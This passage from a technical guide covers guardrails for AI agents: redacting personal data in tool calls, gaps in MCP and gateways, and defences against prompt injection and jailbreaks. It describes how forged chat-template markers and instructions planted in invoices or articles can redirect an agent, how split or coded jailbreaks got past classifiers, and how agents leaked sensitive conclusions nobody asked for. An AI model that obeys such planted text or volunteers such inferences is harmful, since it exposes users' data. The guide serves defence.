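A guard that withholds a record should still return a tool result with the same ID and a short notice in place of the data. If the agent looks up two accounts at once, only the IDs show which record belongs to which call. Deleting the whole part would leave a call without a result, and many interfaces reject such a conversation.

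### Numbers and field names

Replacing a number with a text placeholder changes the field's type, and software that expects a number may then reject the record or crash. A made-up number such as 0 would pass the type check, but it would give the model false information. If the field held a phone number, for example, the agent might offer to call the made-up one.

The guard can delete the field if the schema makes it optional, or set it to `null` if the schema allows that. If the schema allows neither, the guard has to block the record. Storing phone numbers as text avoids the problem and also preserves leading zeros and plus signs.

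Field names cause a different problem. Suppose a billing tool returned balances like this:

```json
{ "balances": { "dana.whitfield@example.com": 40.00,
                "d.whitfield@example.com": 15.50 } }
```

If a guard replaced both addresses with `[EMAIL_REDACTED]`, the object would have two fields with the same name. Most JSON parsers keep only the last, so the 40.00 balance would be lost without an error. Numbered placeholders avoid the collision, but a program that looks up a balance by email address would still find nothing.

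If AISIX finds a match in a field name or a number, it blocks the entire call or result. That is a safe default, but Dana would lose the answer to a billing question because of a phone number the agent didn't need.

It can also produce disruptive false positives. AISIX's only built-in phone detector covers mainland Chinese mobile numbers, so an American company has to write its own pattern. The sample US pattern in Cloudera's *Content filters in Guardrails* would match any standalone string of ten digits. If AISIX used that pattern, it would block every record containing a ten-digit order ID stored as a number.

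Rules for named fields avoid much of this. Redpanda's *Agentic Data Plane* describes a gateway whose policies mask, drop or keep individual fields. By default, a field without a rule passes unchanged, but in allowlist mode the gateway drops every field without a keep rule. That mode suits the customer record because a company could keep only the name. If a developer later added a date of birth, it would stay hidden until someone approved it, but so would a useful new field.

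### Permanent masks and reversible placeholders

A guard has several ways to replace a value, and the choice determines what the model and the application can still do with it:

| Method | Example | Can the model match repeated values? | Can the application restore the original? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type label | `[EMAIL_REDACTED]` | no | no |
| Partial mask | `41******32` | sometimes | no |
| Hash | `<email_hash:a1b2c3d4>` | yes | no |
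| Numbered placeholder | `[EMAIL_1]` | yes | yes, from a stored table |

The partial mask follows a rule in Traefik's *Content Guard*, which leaves two characters visible at each end of a phone number. This helps a person confirm the number, but it reveals part of it to the model.

A *hash* is a code computed from the value, so the same address always gives the same code. Hashes are therefore useful for counting or linking records, but they protect the values less than they appear to. Someone with a list of customers' addresses can hash each one and look for matches. A computer can also try all ten billion ten-digit phone numbers. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents both attacks, as long as the key stays secret.

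LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, has published both permanent and reversible versions of redaction. Its Python class *PIIMiddleware* can block a value, label it, mask part of it or hash it, but has no option to restore it. By default the class checks only user messages, so a developer has to turn on `apply_to_tool_results` before it checks the customer record. It also has no built-in detector for phone numbers.

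LangChain's JavaScript library includes `piiRedactionMiddleware`, a function that redacts reversibly. Before each model call, it replaces each piece of personal information it detects with a marker that contains a unique ID, and stores the original under that ID. If a user gives the social security number `123-45-6789`, the model receives `[REDACTED_SSN_abc123]` and may put that marker in a tool call. The function then restores the number before the tool receives it. LangChain has since deprecated the function, so it's a poor choice for new projects.

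In the support exchange, the model would read `[EMAIL_1]` and write "We will write to [EMAIL_1] when the refund clears." The application would replace the placeholder with Dana's address before showing her the answer. The model provider would never receive the address.

Restoration depends on giving each distinct value its own placeholder. LiteLLM's basic example uses `<PERSON>` for every name. If a message named both Dana and her accountant, the model couldn't tell them apart, and a table mapping placeholders to values couldn't restore the right name. Giving every match a new ID makes two mentions of one address look like two different addresses. Numbering the placeholders and reusing the same one for a repeated value avoids both problems. Each conversation needs its own table, since `[EMAIL_1]` will stand for a different person in the next conversation.

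A sound design can still be implemented incorrectly. In March 2026 firestaerter3, in *fix(presidio): PII token round-trip masking/unmasking for Anthropic native API*, reported that LiteLLM masked values in requests but didn't restore them in Anthropic-format responses. The reported causes included the position error described above and an attempt to restore values from an object that had no copy of the table, which was stored in another object. The proposed fix also searched for fragments of placeholders in case the model had altered them, and an automated reviewer warned that this could corrupt unrelated text. The pull request was closed, so LiteLLM users should test restoration on their installed version.

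Models don't always treat placeholders as ordinary data. In a LiteLLM tutorial, the sample reply to a masked message comments on the "sensitive data placeholders" and advises the user not to share card numbers. A reply like that would confuse Dana, who asked about a double charge. Developers can add a sentence to the system prompt explaining that placeholders stand for real values and that the model should copy them exactly.

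### Placeholders in tool calls

A permanent mask in a tool's arguments can do lasting damage. If the agent calls an email tool with `[EMAIL_REDACTED]` as the recipient, the call will probably fail visibly. But if it calls a tool that updates customer records, the tool may accept the placeholder as text and overwrite Dana's real email address.

LiteLLM can apply Presidio before an MCP call, and one of its sample policies masks card and phone numbers in the arguments. Masking is reasonable for a free-text field, such as a note on a support ticket. If the tool has to act on the argument, the guard should restore the original value or block the call.

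Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* gives an example in which an agent copies contact details from a spreadsheet to a sales database. The MCP client, the program between the model and the tools, replaces the details with placeholders such as `[EMAIL_1]` and `[PHONE_1]` before the model can read them. When another tool call uses a placeholder, the client restores the original, so the details reach the database without passing through the model.

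The application should restore any masked values in a tool call's arguments, check the restored call, run the tool, and then redact the result before the model reads it. If the checks ran first, and the guard had masked the account number on Dana's invoice so that the model called `lookup_customer` with `[ACCOUNT_1]`, the ownership rule would compare this placeholder with `C-2051` and block a legitimate lookup.

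Checks after restoration also catch leaks that earlier checks would miss, because a model can disclose Dana's address without seeing it. If instructions hidden in an invoice led the agent to post `[EMAIL_1]` on a public forum, the text would look harmless until the application restored the address. Anthropic notes that a client can use fixed rules to choose where data may flow. For the support agent, a rule might restore an email address only in the recipient field of the company's own email tool. A placeholder anywhere else would stay as it is, or the guard would block the call.

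athroniaeth's *Tool-call strategies* describes a small open-source project that restores anonymised text by looking up the complete text to find its original. This works even when two values share a placeholder, but only if the text comes back unchanged. A tool argument usually contains one value from a longer text, so restoring it requires a table that matches individual placeholders to their original values instead.

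### Places where a mask cannot be written

On some routes, a gateway can read content but cannot change it. In AISIX, these include passthrough routes, batch and fine-tuning jobs, real-time sessions, messages between agents, and prompts for video generation. If the built-in personal data guard is set to mask email addresses and finds one on these routes, AISIX lets the address through unchanged and records `mask_unsupported`.

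The outcome can depend on which guard finds the match. API7's *Guardrail Behavior* explains that on passthrough routes, Presidio and the commercial guard Lakera block content they can't mask, while the built-in guard forwards it. An operator who switches from Presidio to the built-in guard could therefore leak content that was previously blocked, even though the policy is still set to "mask".

| Where the match is | What a mask rule does |
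|---|---|
| String in a tool's arguments or structured result, AISIX | replaces the match |
| Number or field name in the same places, AISIX | blocks the call or result |
| Passthrough route, AISIX's built-in guard | forwards the match and records it |
| Passthrough route, Presidio or Lakera through AISIX | blocks the request |
| Signed reasoning from Anthropic, any AISIX guard | forwards the match |
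| Streamed response, agentgateway | does not apply |
| Non-string value at a field path, WSO2 | returns an HTTP 500 error |

Signed reasoning is an exception because any edit would invalidate the signature. OpenAI's reasoning items can contain an encrypted copy as well as a readable summary, and AISIX forwards the encrypted copy unchanged even if it masks the summary. In both cases, the reliable choices are to use a block rule on the part or not to send it back.

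agentgateway can reject content in a real-time session but can't mask it, because it can't rewrite the individual frames of data. Timing can have the same effect as a missing write path. LiteLLM's tutorial suggests running Presidio in parallel with the model call to reduce delay. A parallel check can still withhold the answer, but it can't take an address out of a request that the provider already has.

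A mask may also cover only part of the conversation. API7's *Guardrail Policy Behavior* describes a setting, `latest_turn`, that limits a guard to what follows the last assistant message. Agent programs usually resend the whole conversation with every request. When the support agent first sends Dana's record, the record is in the latest turn, so AISIX masks her email address. But the application keeps its original copy and sends it again with her next question. The record is now part of the history, so AISIX forwards the address unmasked. A guard that masks personal data therefore needs the default setting, `all`.

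Rules should block data that must never reach the model, at least on routes where masking doesn't work. Where masking is only a preference, a team can let the match through if someone reviews the `mask_unsupported` records.

### Telling a masked answer from a blocked one

An application has to know what the guardrail did before it can decide what to show the user. Amazon Bedrock makes this harder than it should be by returning the same stop reason, `guardrail_intervened`, whether a guardrail blocks content or only masks a value.

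After a block, the output is the refusal the company wrote in advance, whereas masking leaves a usable answer with placeholders, such as "We will write to {EMAIL} when the refund clears." An application that treats every intervention as a block would discard that answer and show Dana an apology.

AWS tells developers to distinguish masking from blocking by turning on the trace and reading each detection's `action` field, which is `ANONYMIZED` for masked values and `BLOCKED` for blocked content. But the trace also contains each detected value and the model's complete answer before masking, so it returns the data that the guardrail removed.

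An application can extract the outcome and discard the rest. This function reuses the recursive walk `leaves` from the coverage repair:

```python
def guardrail_outcome(response):
    """Return "none", "masked" or "blocked", and discard the trace."""
    trace = response.pop("trace", None) or {}
    actions = {text for path, text in leaves(trace)
               if path.endswith("/action")}
    if response["stopReason"] != "guardrail_intervened":
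        return "none"
    if actions - {"NONE"} == {"ANONYMIZED"}:
        return "masked"
    return "blocked"
```

The function ignores `NONE`, which marks a detection that the guardrail only reports. It returns "blocked" if the trace is missing, so a configuration mistake suppresses the answer without exposing any data. It has to run before any code that logs the response.

### Original values in logs

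Redacting a message before it reaches the model doesn't redact other copies of it. LangChain says that after its reversible redaction function has run, personal data may remain in saved agent state, application logs and traces, tool arguments and results, and the agent's final output. Restoring the original value makes this worse because every later component handles it again.

Logging tools may display originals on purpose. LiteLLM's log page shows administrators the original content next to the masked version. This helps them investigate false positives, but it also lets anyone with access to the page see customers' data.

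LiteLLM also has a mode that masks only the logs, not live traffic, for companies that are allowed to send personal data to a model but not to store it. The mode currently applies only to chat completion requests that LiteLLM logs as successful, so teams that rely on it should check what their logs contain after a failed request.

Failed requests can leak sensitive values in AISIX too. The gateway's own refusals leave out the matched value, but API7's *Choosing a Guardrail Provider* warns that an error raised before the guards run can quote the sensitive value, and the gateway copies that text into the `error_message` field. This field goes to every connected logging system, even one set to receive only metadata. Systems set to receive full content also get the bodies of failed requests, which are unmasked if the request fails before the guards finish.

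A safer log describes the redaction without the data. Kong's *AI Gateway audit log reference*, for example, lists fields for the guardrail's ID and version, the processing time, the reasons for blocks and the masking behaviour. For Dana's record, an entry might be:

```json
{ "part": "toolResult", "id": "call_01",
  "path": "content/0/json/email",
  "rule": "email", "action": "mask", "count": 1 }
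```

An engineer can use this entry to see which field a rule changed and how often, without reading the address. A field name can itself be an email address, so when `redact` refuses a field name, it reports the path of the enclosing object.

The table that links placeholders to originals should stay out of the logs, because anyone who had both could reverse every redaction in the conversation. The application should encrypt the table, restrict access to it and delete it when the conversation no longer needs it.

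## Making the filter and the model read the same content

A guard can fail if the model receives a different version of the message from the one the guard approved, even if the guard applied the right check to every part and redacted without damage. The versions can differ when a tool sends its data in two places, a file is in a form the guard can't read, a gateway rewrites the message, or the content changes after the check.

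### Tool results with two copies of the data

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) tool that returns data in `structuredContent` should also repeat it in a text block in the result's `content` list. The July 2026 MCP specification doesn't require this copy, though, or require the two fields to match. In one of its examples, the text block is a sentence with two users' names and email addresses, while `structuredContent` also includes each user's ID.

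The support agent's lookup tool could return a result like this:

```json
{ "content": [
    { "type": "text", "text": "Found 1 customer: Dana Whitfield." } ],
  "structuredContent": {
    "name": "Dana Whitfield",
    "email": "dana.whitfield@example.com",
    "phone": 4155550132 } }
```

A guard that reads only the text block finds a name, but the model may also get the email address and phone number, depending on the MCP client. *Structured Content vs Content* (2026) checked the source code of 18 open-source projects in June 2026. It lists one project twice because that project's Python and .NET versions behave differently.

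| What the client sends to the model | Clients | What the model would get here |
|---|---|---|
| `content` only | 10 | the sentence |
| `structuredContent` if present, otherwise `content` | 4 | the record |
| both fields | 4 | the sentence and the record |
| both fields, or `structuredContent` alone if `content` is empty | 1 | the sentence and the record |

Even a single client may not always send the same field. Goose, an open-source agent, normally sends `content` but prefers `structuredContent` when it works by writing code.

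In *MCP tool results containing only structuredContent are silently dropped*, Beno (2026) tested which fields of a tool result commercial clients pass to the model. The test tool put a different random marker in each field, and Beno asked the model to repeat every marker. In the code editor Cursor, three models repeated only markers from `content`. When that field was empty, Cursor displayed the structured data on screen but gave the model an empty result. A reply on Cursor's behalf confirmed the bug. Claude Code and the Claude and ChatGPT desktop apps preferred `structuredContent` when both fields had data.

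Someone reviewing the Cursor transcript would therefore think the model had read data that it never received. Cursor's hook for checking tool results also omits `structuredContent`, which is harmless as long as the model doesn't receive that field either. But if Cursor fixes the bug by sending structured data to the model and doesn't update the hook, an existing guard in that hook will start missing content that the model receives.

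Conflicting fields are still uncommon because few tools fill both. *What MCP servers actually put on the wire* (2026) examined 22 popular servers and found that three sent both fields, while the other 19 sent only `content`. But the survey recommends putting a short summary in `content` and the full data in `structuredContent`, to avoid sending everything twice. If more developers follow that advice, guards that read only text will miss more.

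Two versions of the same client could also give the model different data. `structuredContent` once had to be a JSON object, but *Tools inputSchema & outputSchema Conform to JSON Schema 2020-12* (McBride and Hungerford, 2026) extended it to any JSON value. An older client may reject a list in this field and use the text instead. McBride and Hungerford require a server that returns a list to include the same JSON as text, but the text in their own example is a prose summary.

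A gateway can remove the ambiguity by writing the text copy itself, after a guard has checked and redacted the structured data:

```python
import json

def one_version(result):
    """Make the text of a redacted MCP result match its structured data."""
    if "structuredContent" not in result:
        return result
    text = json.dumps(result["structuredContent"])
    others = [block for block in result.get("content", [])
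              if block.get("type") != "text"]
    return {**result, "content": [{"type": "text", "text": text}] + others}
```

Every client then passes on the same data, whichever field it uses. The function discards the server's summary, and clients that send both fields will use more tokens. A team that wants to keep the summary should check both fields and block the result if either fails. Images and embedded files need their own checks in either case.

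Comparing the two fields as strings is a poor alternative because the strings can differ even when the data is the same. The official MCP library for Go writes an identical text copy, but the Python library adds indentation. A guard that compares the fields has to parse the text first.

Clients of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) copy a tool's name, and any arguments its developer has marked, from the request body into HTTP headers so that a gateway can route the request without parsing the body. MCP requires a server that processes the body to reject the request if the two disagree. Otherwise, a gateway could approve the account named in the header while the server looked up a different account named in the body. A guard that redacts a marked argument therefore has to change the header too. If it changes only the body, the server will reject the call, and the original value will remain visible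 in the header to every machine along the way.

### Files and encodings the guard can't read

Programs often put a file in JSON as *base64*, a notation that represents binary data with ordinary characters. If a tool returned a text file containing Dana's email address in this notation, the address would look like this:

```text
ZGFuYS53aGl0ZmllbGRAZXhhbXBsZS5jb20=
```

A pattern for email addresses won't match an address inside a base64-encoded file, but a client that decodes the file will recover the address. In tool results, API7's AISIX gateway reads text blocks, the text of embedded resources, the titles and descriptions of links, and structured data. It doesn't decode base64 files. A tool result containing such a file is still valid JSON, so AISIX has no parsing error to act on, and a setting for unreadable content wouldn't stop the file. A team has to decode these files and extract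 their text before the check, or withhold any file it has no extractor for.

AISIX does detect a body it can't parse at all, such as one that isn't valid UTF-8, the usual text encoding. By default, API7's built-in guard for personal data rejects the request and gives the reason as `unscannable_body`. If the operator sets `fail_open` to true, AISIX lets the request through and records that the request bypassed the guard.

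AISIX withholds a tool result it can't parse if even one guard that reads results is set to fail closed. The result gets through only if all of those guards fail open, or if no guard reads results. Adding a keyword filter could therefore block unparseable results that used to pass, even if they contain none of the keywords.

Failing closed can remove useful tool results. If one result in 200 were unreadable and a typical conversation had a dozen results, about 6% of conversations would lose at least one. Many of these failures would have ordinary causes, such as an old database that uses a different text encoding. Converting its output to UTF-8 before the check is better than letting unreadable results through.

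Teams often use the same setting to handle unreadable content and a guard whose server is down, but the risks are different. The sender chooses a document's encoding, so a policy that lets unreadable documents through also lets the sender decide whether the guard checks them. An outsider usually can't choose when a guard goes offline. A team can therefore reasonably fail open during a short outage and still fail closed on unreadable content from outside the company. AISIX's personal data guard runs inside the gateway and doesn't depend on an outside server, so its `fail_open` setting applies only to unreadable content, and there is rarely a good reason to turn it on.

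### Gateways that rewrite messages

A gateway that serves several model providers has to translate messages between their formats, and it may add or remove parts along the way. LiteLLM's *Message Sanitization for Tool Calling for anthropic models* describes an optional setting, `modify_params`, that repairs conversations Anthropic would reject:

| Problem in the conversation | LiteLLM's repair |
|---|---|
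| A tool call has no result | adds a made-up result |
| A result's ID matches no call | removes the result |
| A message is empty | fills it with a placeholder sentence |

A guard's own edits can cause all three problems. If a guard blocks a tool result by deleting the whole part, LiteLLM adds a result stating that the tool was skipped or that the user interrupted it. For a customer lookup, this is just incorrect. But if the tool has already issued a refund, the model may issue another because it was told that nothing happened.

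If a redaction rule accidentally changes the ID in a tool result, LiteLLM removes the result and records this only in its debug log. The model answers without the data, and the cause is hard to find.

LiteLLM's documentation doesn't specify whether guards run before or after these repairs. A team that uses the setting should test this by sending a conversation with a missing result and checking the guard's log for the made-up text. If the guard runs first, the team can avoid the repair by replacing the withheld data with a truthful notice, such as "The refund was issued. Details withheld."

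Software around an MCP server can also remove structure before any guard reads the result. *What MCP servers actually put on the wire* found that Supabase's server defines output schemas for all its database tools, but a wrapper drops them and never sends structured data, so clients can't validate results against the schemas. Ten of the 22 servers turn their data into prose, Markdown or similar text. A rule that hides `phone` by its path can't match anything in that text, so it should run inside the server, before the conversion.

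### Content that changes after the check

Content can change between the check and its use. For example, an MCP tool can return a link to a file. A guard may download the file, approve it and pass on the link, but the client or the model provider then downloads the file again and may receive different content. The website's owner may have edited the file for innocent reasons, or may serve different content to different visitors. The guard can prevent this mismatch by downloading the file once, checking it and sending the checked copy in place of the link.

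Tool calls have the same weakness when a person has to approve them. The Model Context Protocol specification advises clients to show the user a tool's inputs before calling it. If a hook changes the arguments after the user approves them, the call that runs is not the one the user approved. For example, an employee might approve a refund of 40.00, and a later step might convert the amount into another currency. The application should make such changes first, show the final arguments, and store a hash of them with the approval. Just before the tool runs, the application can hash the arguments again and stop the call if the hashes differ.

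Cleaning text after a check can also invalidate the check. If a program removes a forbidden string from the middle of a sentence, the text on either side joins and may form a new word or marker. The program therefore has to repeat the removal until nothing changes, and the guard has to read the cleaned text rather than the original.

### Reserved tokens between parts

Even if the provider receives exactly the request that the guard approved, its software still joins the parts into one sequence of tokens. The markers between parts are reliable only if text inside a part can't be tokenized as a marker.

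A *tokenizer*, the program that turns text into tokens, assigns a number to each token in its vocabulary. Model developers reserve some of these numbers for markers. In a safe design, the server tokenizes the text of each part separately and inserts the markers by number. If an invoice contains the written form of a marker, those characters become several ordinary tokens.

A less carefully designed server joins the markers and the content into one string and tokenizes it. The tokenizer then can't distinguish a marker that the template added from the same characters in an invoice, so it gives both the reserved number. The model reads the invoice as if it ended at those characters, and may treat the text after them as coming from the developer.

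*Prompt injection*, part of the documentation for the open-source personal agent OpenClaw, warns that some programs for running downloaded models behave this way. OpenClaw therefore removes the written markers of several model families, including Llama, Gemma and Mistral, from web pages, emails and files before the model reads them. It also adds its own labels around this material to identify it as untrusted and name its source. According to OpenClaw, commercial providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic already clean requests on their own servers.

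Removing written markers is a useful second layer, but it depends on a list that someone has to update for every new model family. It also damages legitimate text, such as a manual that explains chat templates. Separate tokenization has neither problem, and OpenClaw itself recommends server settings that split or escape the markers, where such settings exist. *Escaping* a marker means rewriting its characters so that the tokenizer treats them as ordinary text.

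A company that runs its own model can verify the result by counting reserved tokens. If the chat template adds one at the start and one at the end of each message, the four-message support exchange should contain eight. A ninth must have come from the content, and the server should refuse to run the model.

### Training models to separate instructions from data

Reserved tokens prevent text from forging a boundary, but a document can still imitate one in ordinary tokens, for example with a heading that looks like a message from the developer. Because a model can attribute text to a speaker based on its style as well as the markers around it, model developers also train models to distinguish the parts of the input.

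In 2024, researchers at OpenAI proposed the *instruction hierarchy*. They trained a model to follow the higher-ranked source when sources gave conflicting instructions. StruQ, also from 2024, separates the instruction from the data with reserved markers and trains the model to ignore instructions planted in the data. SecAlign extends StruQ by training the model to prefer an answer that ignores the planted instruction over one that follows it.

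A model represents each input token as a list of numbers, and ASIDE (2025) rotates that list for every token that belongs to the data. The word "delete" in an invoice then has a different representation from the same word in the developer's instructions. A fake boundary in the invoice wouldn't change this, because the application has already marked the whole invoice as data.

Companies that buy access to a model can't add these methods, so they depend on the provider's training. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how OpenAI intends its models to behave, ranks instructions by their source. Rules that no one can override come first, followed by instructions from OpenAI, the developer and the user, and then by default guidelines. Tool messages, quoted text, images and the model's own earlier messages have no authority, so the model should ignore instructions in them unless a higher-ranked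 instruction gives them authority.

OpenAI updated the document in August 2026. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list changes concerning teenagers, unsupported premises and how the model describes its own limits, but none concerning the authority of tools.

These ranks give an application's developer a strong reason to keep parts separate. Unquoted text in a user message has the user's authority. If the support application extracted the text of Dana's invoice and pasted it after her question, an instruction planted in the invoice would rank as high as her own request. The instruction would have no authority if the application passed the invoice as quoted text or a tool result. The *Model Spec* provides for such mistakes. In one example, a user pastes an article that ends with a request to search the user's email and forward the matches to a stranger. The model should write the summary the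 user wanted and ask about the request before acting on it.

OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully follow the document. The ranks apply only to instructions, not to facts. If a customer record contained a false note that a manager had approved a refund, the model might treat the note as true, since the tool it used is meant for reading records. The refund tool should therefore look up the approval in the company's own system.

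For the same reason, a developer shouldn't expect a model to distrust text just because it arrives in a tool result. Models learn in training that search results and program output are usually their best source of facts, so they may also trust text an attacker has written there. An explicit warning in the system prompt helps some models with some tasks. A team that relies on either measure should test it on the model it uses.

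### How well current models resist planted instructions

OpenClaw cites a public contest from 2026 in which people made 272,000 attacks on agents in 41 scenarios:

| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |

An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. The figures therefore leave out harmful actions that the agent took openly, which could do just as much damage. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

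Even if each attempt had only an independent 0.5% chance of success, someone who made 200 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from failure. OpenClaw also cites success rates above 80% against the best published defences when attackers adapt to the specific defence. This is compatible with the low contest averages, because contests and adaptive tests measure different things. A model's training makes casual attacks much less likely to succeed, but it can't replace the ownership rule on `lookup_customer` or human approval for large refunds.

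### Checking the final form

A guard is most dependable at the last point before content leaves the application's control. For a model behind an API, this means checking the finished request, after the gateway has translated the format, fetched the linked files and repaired the conversation. For a tool call, it means checking the arguments the tool will receive. Earlier checks can still save time or keep data out of a log, but they don't replace this final check.

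The guard should also reject content that two programs could parse differently. If a tool call's arguments contain `account` twice, one JSON parser may keep the first value and another the last. The ownership rule could then approve Dana's account while the tool looked up someone else's.

Large numbers cause a similar problem. Python reads the account number 9007199254740993 exactly, but JavaScript normally rounds it to 9007199254740992, which could be another customer's account. MCP limits the integers that clients copy into headers to the range that both languages read exactly.

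This function applies both restrictions and rejects invalid text and JSON:

```python
import json

class Ambiguous(Exception):
    pass

def unique_fields(pairs):
    fields = dict(pairs)
    if len(fields) != len(pairs):
        raise Ambiguous("repeated field name")
    return fields

def safe_integer(digits):
    number = int(digits)
    if abs(number) >= 2**53:
        raise Ambiguous("integer too large")
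    return number

def parse_one_way(body):
    """Return the parsed value and fresh JSON to send, or refuse."""
    try:
        value = json.loads(body.decode("utf-8"),
                           object_pairs_hook=unique_fields,
                           parse_int=safe_integer)
        return value, json.dumps(value, allow_nan=False)
    except (ValueError, RecursionError):
        raise Ambiguous("not valid JSON")
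```

The guard checks the parsed value, and the application serializes that value into new JSON and sends it instead of the original bytes, so the receiver gets the same content the guard checked. If arguments or results contain JSON inside a string, that string must also be parsed, checked and serialized again. If the guard redacts anything, the application has to serialize the redacted value, and if a later step changes the message, the guard has to run again.

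## Catching violations spread across parts

Even when a guard reads every part in its final form, a message can break a policy that none of its parts breaks alone. Suppose a clinic uses an agent to arrange appointments, and its policy forbids giving the model a named person's diagnosis. The agent makes two lookups, which return these records:

```json
{ "patient": 48213, "name": "Maria Keller" }
{ "patient": 48213, "diagnosis": "epilepsy" }
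```

A guard that checks records separately can reasonably pass one that contains Maria Keller's name but no medical information, and another that contains an unnamed patient's epilepsy diagnosis. Together, the two records reveal that Keller has epilepsy.

Masking the patient number may not help, because a redaction scheme that reuses one placeholder for a repeated value would write `[PATIENT_1]` in both records and preserve the link. The guard would have to use a different placeholder in each record to break the link.

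### Why separate verdicts aren't enough

Suppose a guard *g* gives each part a score and blocks the message if any score reaches a threshold *t*:

> block if max(g(p₁), …, g(pₙ)) ≥ t

If the guard correctly passes every part on its own, every score is below *t*. The highest score is then also below *t*, so the whole message passes.

Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem. Take two patients, with name records a₁ and a₂ and diagnosis records b₁ and b₂:

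| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | violation | acceptable |
| a₂ | acceptable | violation |

No threshold *t* gives the right answer for all four pairs. To block the pair a₁ and b₁, the guard must give at least one of them a score of *t* or more. If it scores a₁ that high, it also blocks the acceptable pair a₁ and b₂. If it scores b₁ that high, it also blocks the acceptable pair a₂ and b₁.

Adding the scores also fails. Blocking both violations requires g(a₁) + g(b₁) ≥ t and g(a₂) + g(b₂) ≥ t, so the four scores must total at least 2t. Allowing both acceptable pairs requires g(a₁) + g(b₂) < t and g(a₂) + g(b₁) < t, so the same four scores must total less than 2t, which is a contradiction.

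If the guard returns only "pass" or "block" for each part, no formula for combining the verdicts works once there are three patients. At least two of the three name records must get the same verdict, so the verdicts can't show which of those two belongs with a given diagnosis. The guard has to keep some of the content, here the patient number, until it can compare the parts.

### How often models combine the pieces

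*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines this risk by three conditions: the conclusion is sensitive, no single tool result supports it, and two or more results together do. In the paper's example, an agent prepares an expense report from a bank statement, a calendar, a contact list and a search history. It finds that the employee had lunch with a competitor's recruiter and searched for "non-compete validity". The agent then mentions a possible job search in a report to the employee's manager.

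Qiao and colleagues gave six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, 1,000 synthetic tasks of this sort. The models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average, but disclosed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6%, although no task required it. The leakage rate rose from 78.7% when the conclusion depended on two tool results to 93.4% when it depended on five.

Telling four of the models to include only what the task needed helped only a little, lowering their leakage from 89.4% to 87.1% with reasoning off and from 81.4% to 69.8% with it on. Because Qiao and colleagues built every task so that the results it required also contained the pieces, these figures don't estimate how often agents leak in everyday use, but they suggest that a company can't count on the model to keep the pieces apart.

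*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in LLM agents, describes such combinations as the privacy problem that single-step controls address least.

### Checking the parts together

The most direct remedy is to check each part separately and then check them all together. When the records share a key, a short function can do the second check:

```python
def linked_patients(records):
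    """List the patient numbers that connect a name to a diagnosis."""
    seen = {}
    for record in records:
        fields = seen.setdefault(str(record["patient"]), set())
        fields.update(record.keys() & {"name", "diagnosis"})
    return [number for number, fields in seen.items() if len(fields) == 2]
```

Before passing on a new record, the guard runs this function on that record and all earlier ones. If the function returns a patient number, the guard can remove the diagnosis or withhold the record.

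The function can't find links in prose. A doctor's note might describe a seizure "at the 3 November appointment", while the calendar shows that only Maria Keller had an appointment that day. Finding that link requires a guard model that reads both texts. Adding patterns wouldn't help in a gateway such as AISIX, whose patterns never match across separate pieces of structured data.

Rereading everything takes a lot of compute. If an agent receives twelve tool results of 1,000 tokens each, a guard that checks each result once reads 12,000 tokens, while one that also rereads all the earlier results whenever a new one arrives reads 78,000.

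Checking the whole request can also block clean prompts. API7 warns that when a guard in its AISIX gateway reads the full history, one old message that matches a rule blocks every later request in the session. The `latest_turn` setting avoids this by skipping the history. But if the clinic's agent makes its two lookups one after the other, the second tool call counts as the last assistant message, and the first record becomes part of the history. The guard would then never check both records together, even within a single question.

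Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested how much a shared history helps. They gave several agents one table each, such as customer numbers with names or customer numbers with purchases. Another agent then questioned them in turn, following a correct plan for combining the answers. Across 119 scenarios, some combinations were sensitive and others harmless:

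| Defence | Model | Sensitive combinations blocked | Harmless combinations completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reasons alone | Qwen3-32B | 31.1% | 68.9% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.1% | 65.9% |
| | GPT-5 | 70.5% | 63.6% |
| Each agent takes several votes of its own | Qwen3-32B | 97.1% | 57.4% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.7% | 61.0% |
| | GPT-5 | 81.1% | 65.6% |
| Agents share their histories and vote | Qwen3-32B | 86.5% | 70.2% |
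| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.9% | 69.7% |
| | GPT-5 | 88.0% | 66.3% |

In both voting methods, one vote was enough to block. Agents that voted without a shared history also blocked most sensitive combinations, so much of the improvement in blocking came from being stricter. For Qwen and Gemini, sharing histories helped mainly by reducing failures on harmless tasks. Both methods also gave the agents a list of sensitive combinations, which a company would have to write in advance.

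### Judging an answer together with its input

A guard can also check each output alongside the input that led to it. Anthropic published detailed results for this approach in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The system is meant to stop *universal jailbreaks*, methods that get a model to answer most questions in a prohibited field. The tests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

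Anthropic's earlier system used one classifier to check the prompt and another to check the reply alone. Testers got past it by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces across a prompt, or by having the model reply in coded language that made sense only alongside the prompt. The new *exchange classifier* checks the prompt first, then the reply in batches of tokens as the model writes it, using the full conversation as context. Anthropic used its existing input classifier for this without special training, so other teams could try the same with theirs.

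Paid testers found 13 high-risk attacks in 695,000 queries against the earlier system and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. An attack counted as high-risk if it drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. The exchange classifier's rate was about half the earlier system's, but the counts are so small that a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about a quarter of the time if the two systems were equally robust.

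The exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the earlier system. Cunningham and colleagues then cut the cost with a *cascade*, in which a cheap classifier screens everything and sends only suspicious exchanges to a better one:

| System | Compute relative to earlier system | High-risk attacks per million test queries | Refusals in production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
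| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

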